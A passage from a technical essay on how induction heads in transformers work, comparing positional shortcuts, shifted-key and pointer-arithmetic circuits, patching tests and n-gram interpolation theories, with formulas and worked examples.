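These two numbers are consistent. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 16 or 17 positions, including the target, gives the target a weight of about 0.06. If the model turned those weights directly into probabilities, its loss would be −ln 0.06, or about 2.8. So the model had probably narrowed the answer down to about 16 candidates but couldn't distinguish between them. Half of the initial loss disappeared without any precise lookup, so a falling loss on repeated sequences is weak evidence of induction.

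A reader objected that the sequences are periodic, so a model only has to infer the block length and use the first block to predict the rest. The author agreed that an ideal algorithm could do this, but said the question was which circuit the model uses. A purely positional shortcut should look different from a matching circuit, so the experiment included attention patterns, induction scores and ablations.

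The reply works for the broad band in the one-layer model, but not for a model that infers the period exactly, which would attend at lag P − 1 in every sequence and get a high induction score. Only the ablations could then detect such a model. The author corrupted the keys, queries and values separately and found that corrupting the keys raised the loss most. This fits the standard circuit, in which the keys carry the previous token's identity, but keys that are noisy enough would also disrupt a positional head.

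To copy at an inferred period, a model has to find one repeated token, measure the distance, and pass that distance to a head that can use it. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, show that a single rotary head can use such a distance. They trained a 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on a task in which the number at a position indicates how many positions to go back. The model learned heads that attend that many positions back.

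They also prove that one head is enough for any fixed maximum length. In their construction, every key is the same vector, so the tokens at the key positions have no effect on the score. The query for the number *n* is that vector turned back by an angle of *nθ*. After RoPE has turned the query at position *i* by *iθ* and the key at position *j* by *jθ*, the score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(i - n - j)\big)$$

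which is largest at *j* = *i* − *n*, provided *θ* is small enough that the angle doesn't wrap round within the context. If an earlier component wrote "4" at every position of the second copy in the running example, such a head would reproduce the induction stripe. But in the experiment the number was part of the input. The result doesn't show that language models infer periods on their own.

In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the lag of the positional shortcut varies with the sequence. Their training sequences have ℓ filler tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is then at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at (T + 1)/2, so the lag is ℓ + 1. For ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5.

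Kawata and colleagues exposed this shortcut by making the two gaps unequal. With one filler token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. A model that relies on position still outputs the token at position 5. They counted these errors and found that they became rarer as the training data covered a wider range of ℓ. The errors also became rarer in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, though the transition was less sharp.

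Their analysis of a simplified one-layer model explains why variety helps. Each value of ℓ strengthens a different link between two positions, whereas every sequence strengthens the same matching rule. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of ℓ in the training data, the strongest positional link, relative to the matching rule, is roughly

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, (q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\, (q_\ell/\ell)}$$

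R is 1 if ℓ is always 3, and about 0.27 if ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8. The model learns induction when R is below a threshold, which is lower when there are more possible trigger tokens. The theory covers only absolute position encodings, so it can't be used to predict how much ℓ must vary for a rotary model to learn induction.

### Reordering segments within a sequence

The test also excludes an inferred period only if the correct lag changes within the sequence. It does in "cup seven blue run if blue run cup seven", where the second part repeats two segments of the first in the opposite order.

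| Query position | Current token | Earlier occurrence | Induction target | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | blue | 3 | 4 (run) | 2 |
| 7 | run | 4 | 5 (if) | 2 |
| 8 | cup | 1 | 2 (seven) | 6 |
| 9 | seven | 2 | 3 (blue) | 6 |

The row for position 8 is decisive. A head with a fixed offset of 4 attends to "run" at position 4. A head that reuses the correct lag for "blue run" attends to "blue" at position 6. A head can attend to "seven" at position 2 only if it has information about where "cup" occurred earlier. Position 9 is less informative, because a model could find the new lag at "cup" and reuse it for the next token.

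At position 7, the end of a segment, induction predicts "if", but the sequence continues with "cup". Accuracy and loss calculations should therefore exclude this position, although the attention there is still a valid measurement.

For a longer test, one could cut a block of 50 tokens into ten segments of five and repeat them in random order. On average, one segment in ten stays in its original place, so a head fixed at lag 49 would still score 0.1. Rejecting any order that leaves a segment in place lowers that score to zero. High attention to the targets at the start of each segment is then strong evidence against both positional explanations. Low attention there is harder to interpret, because a head that matches several preceding tokens also loses its match when a new segment begins.

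Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this test in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. For a given query, they call a head positional if rearranging the keys leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolic if each key keeps its score wherever it moves. They prove that a head can be both only if all the scores are equal, which makes the attention uniform. To measure this in a real model, they divide the prompt into blocks, swap two of them, and check whether the attention stays in place or moves with the blocks.

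For an induction head, the swapped blocks should contain more than one token. Swapping "run" with "cup" in the first copy of the running example would separate "run" from "blue", so the head wouldn't be expected to follow "run" to its new position. A symbolic result also doesn't identify what the head matches. A duplicate-token head would also produce one, and so would the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2, which uses positions but recomputes them from each match.

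### Measuring positional coupling from the weights

In the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models that Urrutia, Salas and colleagues tested, symbolic heads mostly used slow rotations and positional heads used faster ones. This suggests that a head's weights alone contain some information about whether it attends by position. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure of this kind for rotary models. Write $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ for a head's QK matrix after RoPE has applied the rotation for lag Δ, and $W_{QK}(0)$ for the matrix without rotation. The measure is

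$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\Delta) - W_{QK}(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0)\rVert^2}$$

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *D* contains the lags 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is 0, the score for a given query and key is the same at all of these lags. The more the rotation changes the matrix, the higher ρ is.

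Bento used rank correlations to compare ρ with each head's induction score on repeated random sequences. These correlations measure how similarly ρ and the induction score order the heads.

| Model | Correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

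Strong induction heads therefore tend to have weights that respond little to position, as expected if they match content. If fixed-offset heads had produced most of the high scores, the correlation should have been positive.

Bento calls a low ρ necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is not sufficient because induction requires several heads, and the later head's weights don't show whether an earlier head supplies the previous token's identity. A head with a low ρ might also match something else.

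"Necessary" is too strong for the evidence. The correlations are far from perfect, and in Mistral-7B, finding the ten strongest heads requires including almost a third of all heads. Bento also describes ρ as a measure of capacity and notes that a head with a high ρ may ignore position on a particular input. Such a head could presumably perform induction on that input.

A low ρ does not rule out a fixed offset either, unless it is exactly 0. The measure covers the whole QK matrix, including directions that real tokens hardly use. Cheng and colleagues found that the token embeddings of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B share a large common component, and a fixed-offset head in the first layer can work from that component alone. A head could therefore have a low ρ and still attend by position on actual text. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the constant part of the queries and keys comes mainly from bias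 terms, the fixed vectors that the model adds to each query and key. The formula for ρ doesn't include these terms, and Bento tested only models without them.

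## Finding out how the match is computed

A stripe that follows the tokens when segments change places comes from a lookup. At least two circuits can perform this lookup and produce the same stripe. The later head compares tokens in one circuit and positions in the other.

### Two circuits for the same lookup

The standard circuit could also be called the shifted-key circuit, because each key describes the token one position earlier. In pointer arithmetic, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head.

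| | Shifted-key circuit | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends | From position 4 to position 3 | From position 8 to position 3 |
| Earlier head writes | "The previous token is blue", at position 4 | "The match is at position 3", at position 8 |
| Later head's query at position 8 | "blue" | Position 3, moved forward to 4 |
| Later head's key at position 4 | "The previous token is blue" | Position 4 |

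As before, $e(t)$ and $p_i$ are the embeddings of token *t* and position *i*. Write *m* for the position of the earlier occurrence. In the shifted-key circuit, the term that produces the stripe is the one already given for the standard circuit:

$$e(t_i)\,W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}^{prev})^{\top}e(t_{j-1})^{\top}$$

In pointer arithmetic it is

$$p_m\,W_{OV}^{dup}\,W_{QK}\;p_j^{\top}$$

The shifted-key term contains only token identities. Position matters one step earlier, when the previous-token head attends to position *j* − 1. The pointer term contains only positions and is large when *j* = *m* + 1, and token identity matters one step before that, when the duplicate-token head finds the match.

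In both circuits the later head has to learn which vectors to pair. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the previous-token head's output as a remapped embedding, so "blue" has one vector as a current token and another as a previous token. The later head has to pair these two vectors, whereas in a pointer circuit it has to pair each position's vector with the next position's. If position vectors lie on a circle, with $p_j = (\cos\omega j, \sin\omega j)$, a rotation by ω maps every position to the next. The score is then $\cos(\omega(m+1-j))$, which is largest at *j* = *m* + 1. The learned position embeddings of GPT-2 small form a helix, so such a rotation is at least plausible there.

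### The evidence for pointer arithmetic

Olsson and colleagues reported pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 in 2022, but they described the circuit only briefly and showed no data for it. Their own models could not use it, because those models add position information to the queries and keys but not to the residual stream. A duplicate-token head in such a model can attend to the first "blue", but it has no position embedding to copy from position 3.

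This argument assumes that position can't enter the residual stream in any other way. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* constructs a transformer without positional encoding that recovers each token's position in its first block and performs induction with two more layers. It can recover positions because each position can attend to a different number of tokens. For example, a head that attends evenly gives the start token a weight of 1/(*i* + 1) at position *i*, which determines *i*. But the construction uses the recovered positions to build a previous-token head, and it doesn't show that trained models recover positions to make pointers.

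Models with rotary encodings have a similar problem, because RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so a duplicate-token head has no position embedding to fetch. The model would have to recover the position first, or calculate the distance to the match and pass it to a head that can attend back a given number of positions. No published work appears to report such a circuit in a rotary language model.

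Later work does not appear to have confirmed the claim about GPT-2 either. *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for the circuit in GPT-2 small, on its two-name completion task, using path patching, which replaces only what an earlier component contributes to one chosen input of a later head. The previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2 were the main contributors to the induction heads' keys, while patching contributions to the queries had no significant effect. This supports the shifted-key circuit for those heads on that task, but it does not show what the larger versions of GPT-2 do. Also, if each patch changed only one head, several heads that fetch the same pointer could hide one another's effect.

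Two other findings resemble evidence for pointer arithmetic but do not confirm it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five positional heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2, but these re-encode the query's own position, whereas a pointer needs the position of the earlier match. In the psychological model in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, the current word retrieves the context in which it occurred before, and this context is the cue for the next word. The context plays the role of position, so the model resembles pointer arithmetic. But its good fit to induction heads concerns only where they attend, which is the same in both circuits.

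### Replacing only the keys or only the query

The two circuits respond differently if one changes the inputs to the later head's keys and query separately. A second text, "blue seven cup run if cup seven blue", swaps the first "cup" and the first "blue" of the running example. The token at position 8 is "blue" in both texts, but the earlier "blue" is now at position 1. One can run both texts, save the vectors that enter the later head, and then recompute its attention on the original text with either the keys or the query taken from the second text.

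| Taken from the second text | Shifted-key circuit attends to | Pointer arithmetic attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Keys only | 2 | 4 |
| Query only | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

These predictions come from the two formulas, not from measurements. They are about where the stripe moves, which is more informative than whether it disappears, because noisy keys would damage both circuits.

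Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) show in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that the choice of replacement text matters too. They studied a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. For each input to the induction heads, they computed a few paths from the original text and all the others from an unrelated text. They measured how closely the model's loss on each token matched the original. On their scale, 100% means the same loss on every token, and 0% means a mismatch as large as when both induction heads run entirely on unrelated text.

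| Input | Paths kept | Score | Wider or revised set of paths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The current token's embedding | 48.7% | Also the current token through first-layer heads | 72.6% |
| Key | Everything through the previous-token head | 53.3% | Only the token before the key position, through any first-layer head | 55.8% |
| Value | The attended token's embedding | 64.1% | Also the attended token through first-layer heads | 86.2% |

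Restricting all three inputs at once gave 28.2% with the narrow sets and 48.6% with the revised ones. Letting the query and key use a window of three recent tokens raised this to 55.2%, which suggests the heads match more than one token. The minimal two-head circuit was therefore a poor approximation even in a small model, at least on natural text.

An earlier head's influence on an induction head's query is not enough to show that the earlier head supplies a pointer. This model also keeps position embeddings out of the residual stream, so it can't use pointer arithmetic in the form reported for GPT-2. Yet cutting the earlier heads out of the query removed about half of the effect, largely because the induction heads also read the current token after first-layer heads had processed it.

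Swapping "cup" and "blue" avoids most of this problem. The current token and its recent neighbours, at positions 6 to 8, are the same in both texts, and only the position of the earlier match changes. If a shifted-key head matches several tokens, its attention would move less cleanly to position 2, because "blue" is the only word before that position.

### Shifting and averaging the position embeddings

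In a model with absolute position embeddings, one can also change the positions directly, by giving only the later head's keys the embedding of the next position. Moving every position in the text by the same amount would not help, because the fetched position and the keys would move together. With only the keys changed, position 3 would have a key for position 4, so a pointer circuit should attend to position 3, at lag 5, while a shifted-key circuit should still attend to position 4. These predictions are also derived rather than measured.

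Averaging neighbouring position embeddings looks like a simpler test, because a pointer apparently can't distinguish positions 3 and 4 if they have the same embedding. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, published online, averaging the embeddings in groups of 5, 10 or 20 positions left the output almost unchanged. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. After a series of requests to repeat a string, the model still gave over 99% probability to "apple" as the start of "apple orange", and to "orange" when the order was reversed.

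This does not rule out pointer arithmetic, because previous-token heads also need positions and they survived too. The attention pattern of head 4.11 was nearly identical with groups of ten. The model can also get information about order from the rule that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Early heads that attend roughly evenly over the earlier text leave traces of position in the residual stream that later heads can use. Blocking every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted the pattern of 4.11 even though the position embeddings were intact.

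The previous-token heads before 4.11 use these traces in an indirect way:

1. Their scores rise with position, so among nearby tokens the later ones get more attention.
2. The model blocks attention to future tokens, which leaves the current token as the latest candidate.
3. The heads give a low score to tokens that match the current one, which removes the current token and leaves the previous one.

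This works only approximately. Heads 2.2 and 3.3 give their second-strongest diagonal about a third as much attention as the previous-token diagonal. In head 4.11, the ratio is 0.01. That head appears to combine the signals from the earlier heads, and its scores have a separate peak at the previous token. Because of step 3, identical neighbouring tokens disrupt these heads, so test blocks should not contain any.

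A pointer circuit couldn't use the same shortcut, because its target lies in the middle of the available text, where blocking future tokens doesn't remove the positions just after the target. The circuit would need to distinguish single positions, but it could read them from the traces in the residual stream instead of the original embeddings. A test for this circuit should therefore average the position information just before the later head. The author isolated this information by running the model on one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the mean from the residual stream at each layer. Averaging it in groups of ten badly damaged head 2.2 but had little effect on head 4.11. Nobody appears to have applied this test to the keys of an induction head.

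The same author did test how 4.11 affects copying. The prompt was a request to repeat "ninja turtle pirate" and ended after the second "ninja", where the model gave "turtle" a 99% probability. The author then changed the attention of 4.11 so that it would mark "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the token after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. This raised "pirate" to 65% and lowered "turtle" to 26%. A shifted-key circuit predicts this change, whereas a pure pointer circuit would still find "ninja" and move one position forward to "turtle". Without the doubling, changing the attention made little difference, possibly because other previous-token heads still supplied the original information.

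### A token with two earlier occurrences

Suppose the current token occurs at two earlier positions, each followed by a different token. In a shifted-key circuit, the key at each following position contains the current token, so both positions get the full match score. In pointer arithmetic, a duplicate-token head that attends equally to both occurrences writes the average of their position vectors, so each following position gets only half the usual score.

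For example, if a full match scores 6 points above each of 18 other keys, two full matches give the followers a combined weight of $2e^6/(2e^6+18)$, or about 0.98. Two half matches, each scoring 3 points above the other keys, give them $2e^3/(2e^3+18)$, or about 0.69. Measuring the scores before the softmax is safer, because a pointer circuit with very large scores could have them halved and still put nearly all its attention on the followers.

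An averaged pointer can also indicate the wrong position. If the position vectors turn slowly, the average of positions 3 and 9 points close to the direction of position 6, and the later head would attend to position 7. All of this is derived, not measured, and it assumes that the duplicate-token head divides its attention evenly. If the head attends mostly to the more recent occurrence, it fetches an ordinary pointer to that one. A shifted-key head might also attend more to recent text, so attention to only one follower doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms.

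### How much identity a head can carry

Both circuits have to identify one token among tens of thousands using few dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head uses only 64, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. In an informal analysis published online, the author argues that the usual account of induction doesn't explain this compression. In the running example, position 4 has to hold both "run" and a copy of "blue", and "run" then has to pass through the later head's OV circuit.

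Matching needs less precision than copying, because the key only has to distinguish "blue" from the other tokens in the context. If token embeddings were random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest of 1,000 other tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the right one, and the closest of 50,000 about 0.5. Real embeddings aren't random, and similar words are closer than this, but a compressed copy can still be good enough to rank the right token highest.

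The circuit might handle the compression in one of two proposed ways. In the first, "run" uses only part of the space at position 4, and a compressed "blue" goes into the rest. The quality of the copy would then depend more on the token being copied than on the token being matched. In the second, the previous-token head subtracts "blue", so position 4 holds "run" minus "blue". The later head copies this difference to position 8, where the "blue" already in the residual stream cancels the subtracted part.

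One test of these ideas used a two-layer attention-only model and sequences in which a random pair A B occurs once and A returns at the end. It measured how much the log-odds of B fell when all the tokens except the last were shuffled. The drop was large for almost every token, but its size varied widely. It varied about as much with the matched token as with the copied one, contrary to the separate-space hypothesis. Tokens with output vectors close to B's got a boost about halfway between B's and that of random tokens, which suggests that copying loses some detail. The conclusion was that neither hypothesis explained the behaviour well. An induction test should therefore average over many tokens, since a weak result for a few may reflect compression and not a different circuit.

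### A shared subspace between the two heads

Compression works only if the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested this in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* by multiplying the matrices that connect the two heads, $W_{QK}(W_{OV}^{prev})^{\top}$ in the notation above. If the product is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is high when the current token and the previous-token information are similar.

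They first trained a two-layer rotary model, with one head per layer, on 64-token sequences, each containing a repeated segment. At around 2,000 training steps, the model suddenly learned to copy longer segments drawn from a different distribution of tokens. At the same time, the diagonal of the product grew and the main directions of the two matrices became aligned. The first head attended to the previous token even on completely random sequences, and the second matched tokens. This model had therefore learned the shifted-key circuit.

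The same alignment appeared in GPT-2 and in larger models, including rotary ones such as Llama 3 and Mistral. Song and colleagues compared the highest-scoring previous-token and induction heads with random pairs of heads, and found that the selected pairs had larger diagonals and better-aligned directions. Exchanging QK matrices among the induction heads reduced the probability of correct copying only mildly, while replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads reduced it a lot. The same swaps with the previous-token heads' OV matrices gave similar results. Many heads seem to share a set of directions, so a test that replaces one previous-token head may underestimate the circuit's effect because other heads write to the same directions.

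A further experiment tested the main directions that the induction heads' keys read from the residual stream, 50 in GPT-2 and a twentieth of all dimensions in the other models. It edited a quarter of all attention heads. Copying accuracy fell slightly when the edited heads could use only these directions, and heavily when they could use everything except these directions.

That experiment alone doesn't exclude pointer arithmetic, because the positions in a pointer circuit's keys could lie in the same directions. The alignment with the previous-token heads' output is better evidence for shifted keys, though a head could also use pointers. An equivalent test for pointers in GPT-2 would calculate $p_m W_{OV}^{dup} W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}$ for every pair of positions and check for a peak at *j* = *m* + 1. The test should use the position information at each head's layer, since GPT-2's later layers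 represent positions differently from its original embeddings.

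## Separating exact matching from n-gram statistics

An induction circuit looks up an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers use the term "n-gram statistics" for two other processes that can lead to the same prediction. The first, a rival to induction, relies on statistics learned in training. A model that has learned that "Press" often follows "Associated" doesn't need an earlier occurrence. The second is closely related to induction. The model counts what followed similar stretches of text in the current context and averages over the results.

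### N-grams learned in training

The simplest learned n-gram is a bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens, which a model can store without attention. An attention head can store a skip-trigram, which has the form A … B → C. At B, the head attends to an earlier A at any distance and raises the logit of C. For example, at "them" in "prevent them", a head can attend to "prevent" and raise the logit of "from".

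A head that attends to one word and predicts another is not copying. The skip-trigrams that look like induction have the form B … A → B, where the head predicts the same word it attends to. The copying heads in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues implemented skip-trigrams of this form. For example, at "Associated", such a head attends to an earlier "Press" and predicts "Press" again.

A simple control is to separate "Associated" and "Press" in the earlier text. If "Press" has occurred only in "the Press secretary", an induction head has nothing to match at "Associated", but the skip-trigram head still attends to "Press".

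In a small language model, heads that store n-grams can greatly outnumber induction heads. In 2024, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* classified all 16 heads of a two-layer model without MLPs. Two were induction heads, two were previous-token heads, and one attended almost entirely to the current token. The other 11 were "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of typically three or four tokens that need not be adjacent. One of these heads handled "Associated Press", "prevent … from" and "keep … safe", and three specialised in matching pairs such as brackets or "neither … nor".

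To classify a head, the study replaced the head's output with its average and looked for tokens that the model then predicted worse. It kept the 1,000 most affected tokens from 100,000 text samples and sorted them automatically into induction patterns, bracket-like patterns, skip n-grams and ordinary n-grams, in that order.

The order of the categories matters because a token can fit several. A token counts as an induction pattern if it completes a repeated sequence and the head attends most to that token's first occurrence. A head that has merely learned "Associated Press" can meet this condition at the second "Associated". The two induction heads also have high induction scores, so their label doesn't depend on this sorting alone. But a count of induction patterns on ordinary text can include learned n-grams.

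Cooperation between an early and a late head isn't specific to induction either. The same model has a second-layer head that matches brackets, and bracket matching explains 98% of the tokens this head affects most. With nested brackets, the head relied on multigram heads in the first layer. Removing only their contribution to its input raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones by the end of training. The first-layer multigram heads also showed K-composition with the multigram heads above them. A high composition score is therefore evidence for the standard induction circuit only if the earlier head is a previous-token head.

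### When the context contradicts a learned bigram

Replacing an expected continuation with an unlikely one makes induction and learned n-gram statistics favour different tokens. If a prompt contains "Associated kettle" instead of "Associated Press", induction favours "kettle" at the next "Associated", while the learned statistics favour "Press".

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* derives a formula for this conflict in a two-layer transformer with hand-set weights. An MLP stores the learned bigrams, and a standard induction circuit adds evidence from the context. If both attention layers are sharp, the logit of token *v* after the current token *q* is approximately

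$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

Here $\pi(v \mid q)$ is the learned probability that *v* follows *q*, $f(v)$ is the number of times *v* has followed *q* in the context, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head's output. A small correction applies if *q* is also the first token of the sequence. The first term is never positive, so in this model learned statistics only suppress unlikely tokens. A pair that never occurred in training gets a small minimum probability, because if it were zero, the model could never predict the pair, however often it appeared in the context.

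Suppose the learned probability is 0.9 for "Press" and one in a million for "kettle". The first terms are then about −0.1 and −13.8. If "kettle" is the only word that has followed "Associated" in the context, it has the higher total only if τ is above 13.7. Ten occurrences of "Associated kettle" would have the same effect as one, because the formula uses the proportion of continuations, which is already 100%.

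A model that still predicts "Press" may have a working induction head with too little influence on the output to change the prediction. The head's attention to "kettle" and its direct effect on the logit of "kettle" are better evidence of whether the head works than the final prediction is.

### Counting in the context

The second term of the formula describes a head that counts what followed one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyses heads that compare longer contexts and also use partial matches. The sequences come from order-*k* Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last *k* tokens. Each sequence has its own probabilities, so a model can't memorise them in training and has to estimate them from the context.

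At position T, the head compares the last *k* tokens with the *k* tokens before each candidate position *s*. The match mask lists where they agree:

$$M_s = \{\, r \in \{1,\dots,k\} : x_{T-r+1} = x_{s-r} \,\}$$

In the running example, with T = 8 and *k* = 2, the current context is "seven blue". The candidate "run" at position 4 also follows "seven blue", so its mask is {1, 2}. If the text there had been "cup blue run", only the more recent token, "blue", would match, and the mask would be {1}.

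The circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues construct has two layers:

1. In the first layer, *k* fixed-offset heads attend 1, 2, …, *k* positions back. They give every position a copy of the *k* tokens before it.
2. In the second layer, one head compares these copies. A candidate's score is the sum of a weight $\beta_r$ for every *r* in its mask.
3. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head averages the tokens at the candidate positions with those weights.

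The resulting probability of token *m* is

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

The sums run over all possible masks. $N_M$ is the number of candidates with mask *M*, $N_M(m)$ is the number of those where the token is *m*, and $\beta_M$ is the sum of the weights in the mask. V is the vocabulary size. The terms with κ come from the start token and disappear if there isn't one.

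For *k* = 1 and a large β, this is the proportion $f(v)/\sum f(v')$ from the previous formula. For larger *k*, it extends the shifted-key circuit to several tokens. The query must then include information from earlier tokens too, so the circuit combines K-composition with Q-composition. This is consistent with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' finding that a window of three recent tokens described their induction heads better than a single token.

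### The attention scale

The size of the β weights, which D'Angelo and colleagues call the attention scale, determines how much partial matches count. Take contexts of two tokens, no start token, and the same β for both positions. Suppose there are eight candidates:

- one full match, followed by C
- two half matches, followed by D
- five positions with no match, followed by E

With β = 2, the full match has a weight of $e^4$, or 54.6. The two half matches have a total weight of $2e^2$, or 14.8, and the five non-matches have a total weight of 5. Dividing each by their sum, 74.4, gives the probabilities.

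| β | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.415 | 0.305 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

At β = 0, the head ignores the preceding tokens and reproduces only how often each token occurred. At β = 4, it copies almost entirely from the full match.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, the prediction is a mixture of n-gram estimates of every length from 0 to *k*. The share of the estimates based on *i* matching tokens is

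$$\lambda_i = \frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j K_j}, \qquad \gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$$

$K_i$ is the number of candidates that match at every position in a given set of *i* positions, summed over all such sets. A full match therefore also counts towards the shorter contexts. In the example, $K_0$ is 8, $K_1$ is 4 and $K_2$ is 1. With β = 2, two-token contexts contribute 55% of the prediction, one-token contexts 34%, and overall token frequencies 11%. With β = 1, the shares are 17%, 39% and 45%, in the same order.

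Statistical language models used similar mixtures long before transformers, because long contexts are often too rare to give reliable counts. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing combines estimates from contexts of different lengths using fixed weights, but the circuit's weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains. The circuit also uses matches with gaps, such as a match on the second-to-last token but not on the last one.

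Another older method, Katz back-off, uses the longest context for which it has data and turns to a shorter one only when it has no data for the longer one. The circuit approaches this behaviour when β is very large. If there is no full match, the head attends to the best partial matches, so even a head with very sharp attention can attend to tokens that followed a different context.

### The start token as a pseudo-count

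A head that counts only exact matches gives zero probability to anything that has not yet followed the current context. The usual remedy is to add a small constant α, called a pseudo-count, to every count. D'Angelo and colleagues show that attention to the start token can do this. In their construction, the start token's vector has the same value for every token in the vocabulary, so attending to it adds the same amount to each prediction. If its score is $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha V)$ and β is very large, the estimate becomes

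$$p(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha V}$$

where N is the number of exact matches and N(*m*) is the number followed by *m*.

Suppose V = 5, α = 1, and the current context has occurred once before, followed by C. C then has probability 2/6, and each of the other four tokens has probability 1/6. The head puts 5/6 of its attention on the start token and 1/6 on the match. After ten exact matches, the matches together get 10/15 of the attention. A head can therefore attend heavily to the start token even when it has found a match, and a low prefix-matching score may partly reflect this smoothing.

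The start token's function is less clear in a language model, where its vector is learned. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the vector during training, and their construction reads the head's average directly as probabilities. A language model computes logits first, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Attention to the start token could still make the prediction less certain by leaving less weight for the matched tokens. Measuring the head's output when it attends to the start token can distinguish these effects.

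### What trained transformers learned

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory with *k* = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, which gives 25 possible contexts. They compared three kinds of model:

- the hand-built circuit
- a simplified two-layer transformer with the same architecture but trained weights
- a standard two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings, layer normalisation and an MLP

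Training lasted a million steps with 32 sequences per step, and only the prediction after the last token counted. Each model was measured by how far its predictions were from the true probabilities.

In the first task, the probabilities for each context were independent of those for every other context. Adding α to the exact counts is then the best possible method, and α was 1. Without a start token, the circuit with β = 100 counted only exact matches and did badly on short sequences. It came close to the best possible predictions when β varied with the sequence length T according to the approximation

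$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{V}{\left(1 + \alpha V^{k+1}/(T-k-1)\right)^{1/k} - 1}\right)$$

This gives a β of about 1.6 for 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024. Longer sequences contain more exact matches, so the head relies less on partial ones. At length 64, an exact match gets about 59 times the weight of a non-match. But exact matches are rare, and if all contexts are equally common, they receive only about 43% of the total attention, while half matches receive 45%.

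Without a start token, the trained models also spread their attention over exact and partial matches. With one, they attended to the exact matches and the start token, and their predictions came close to the best possible. Adding a start token to the hand-built circuit made it work well even at β = 100.

In the second task, contexts that ended in the same token had similar probabilities, so a partial match was informative. All three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly better than adding any fixed α. The hand-built circuit had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ for the most recent token and $\beta_2$ for the one before. The trained models attended to partial matches even with a start token. They also learned a larger $\beta_1$ than $\beta_2$, which fits the task because contexts with the same last token had more similar probabilities, on average, than contexts that shared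 only the token before it.

This is good evidence that the circuit exists in small trained transformers, since the attention patterns, weights and predictions all matched the construction. It is weaker evidence that training finds the circuit unaided. For the setting without a start token, D'Angelo and colleagues show the weights of a trained model whose first layer began as a set of copying heads, although training could change them. Partial matches are also far more common with a vocabulary of five tokens than with one of 50,000. D'Angelo and colleagues leave larger models and natural text to future work.

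### Why a block of distinct tokens is not enough

When a block of distinct tokens is repeated, each token in the second copy has one earlier occurrence and therefore one continuation. A head that copies from a single match and a head that averages over all matches both attend to that continuation, which has a count of 1 out of 1 in both formulas above.

Partial matches don't distinguish the two heads either, because after the first token of the second copy, any candidate that matches one of the last two tokens also matches the other.

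The height of the stripe depends on β but is not a reliable measure of it. Halfway through the second copy of a 50-token block, the full match competes with about 74 other positions. With β = 2, the full match gets about 42% of the attention, while each of the others gets less than 1%. The stripe is still clear, but attention to the start token or weak matching could also explain its lower height.

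Telling the two heads apart therefore requires sequences in which the current token has more than one continuation, or in which contexts match only in part.

### Conflicting continuations

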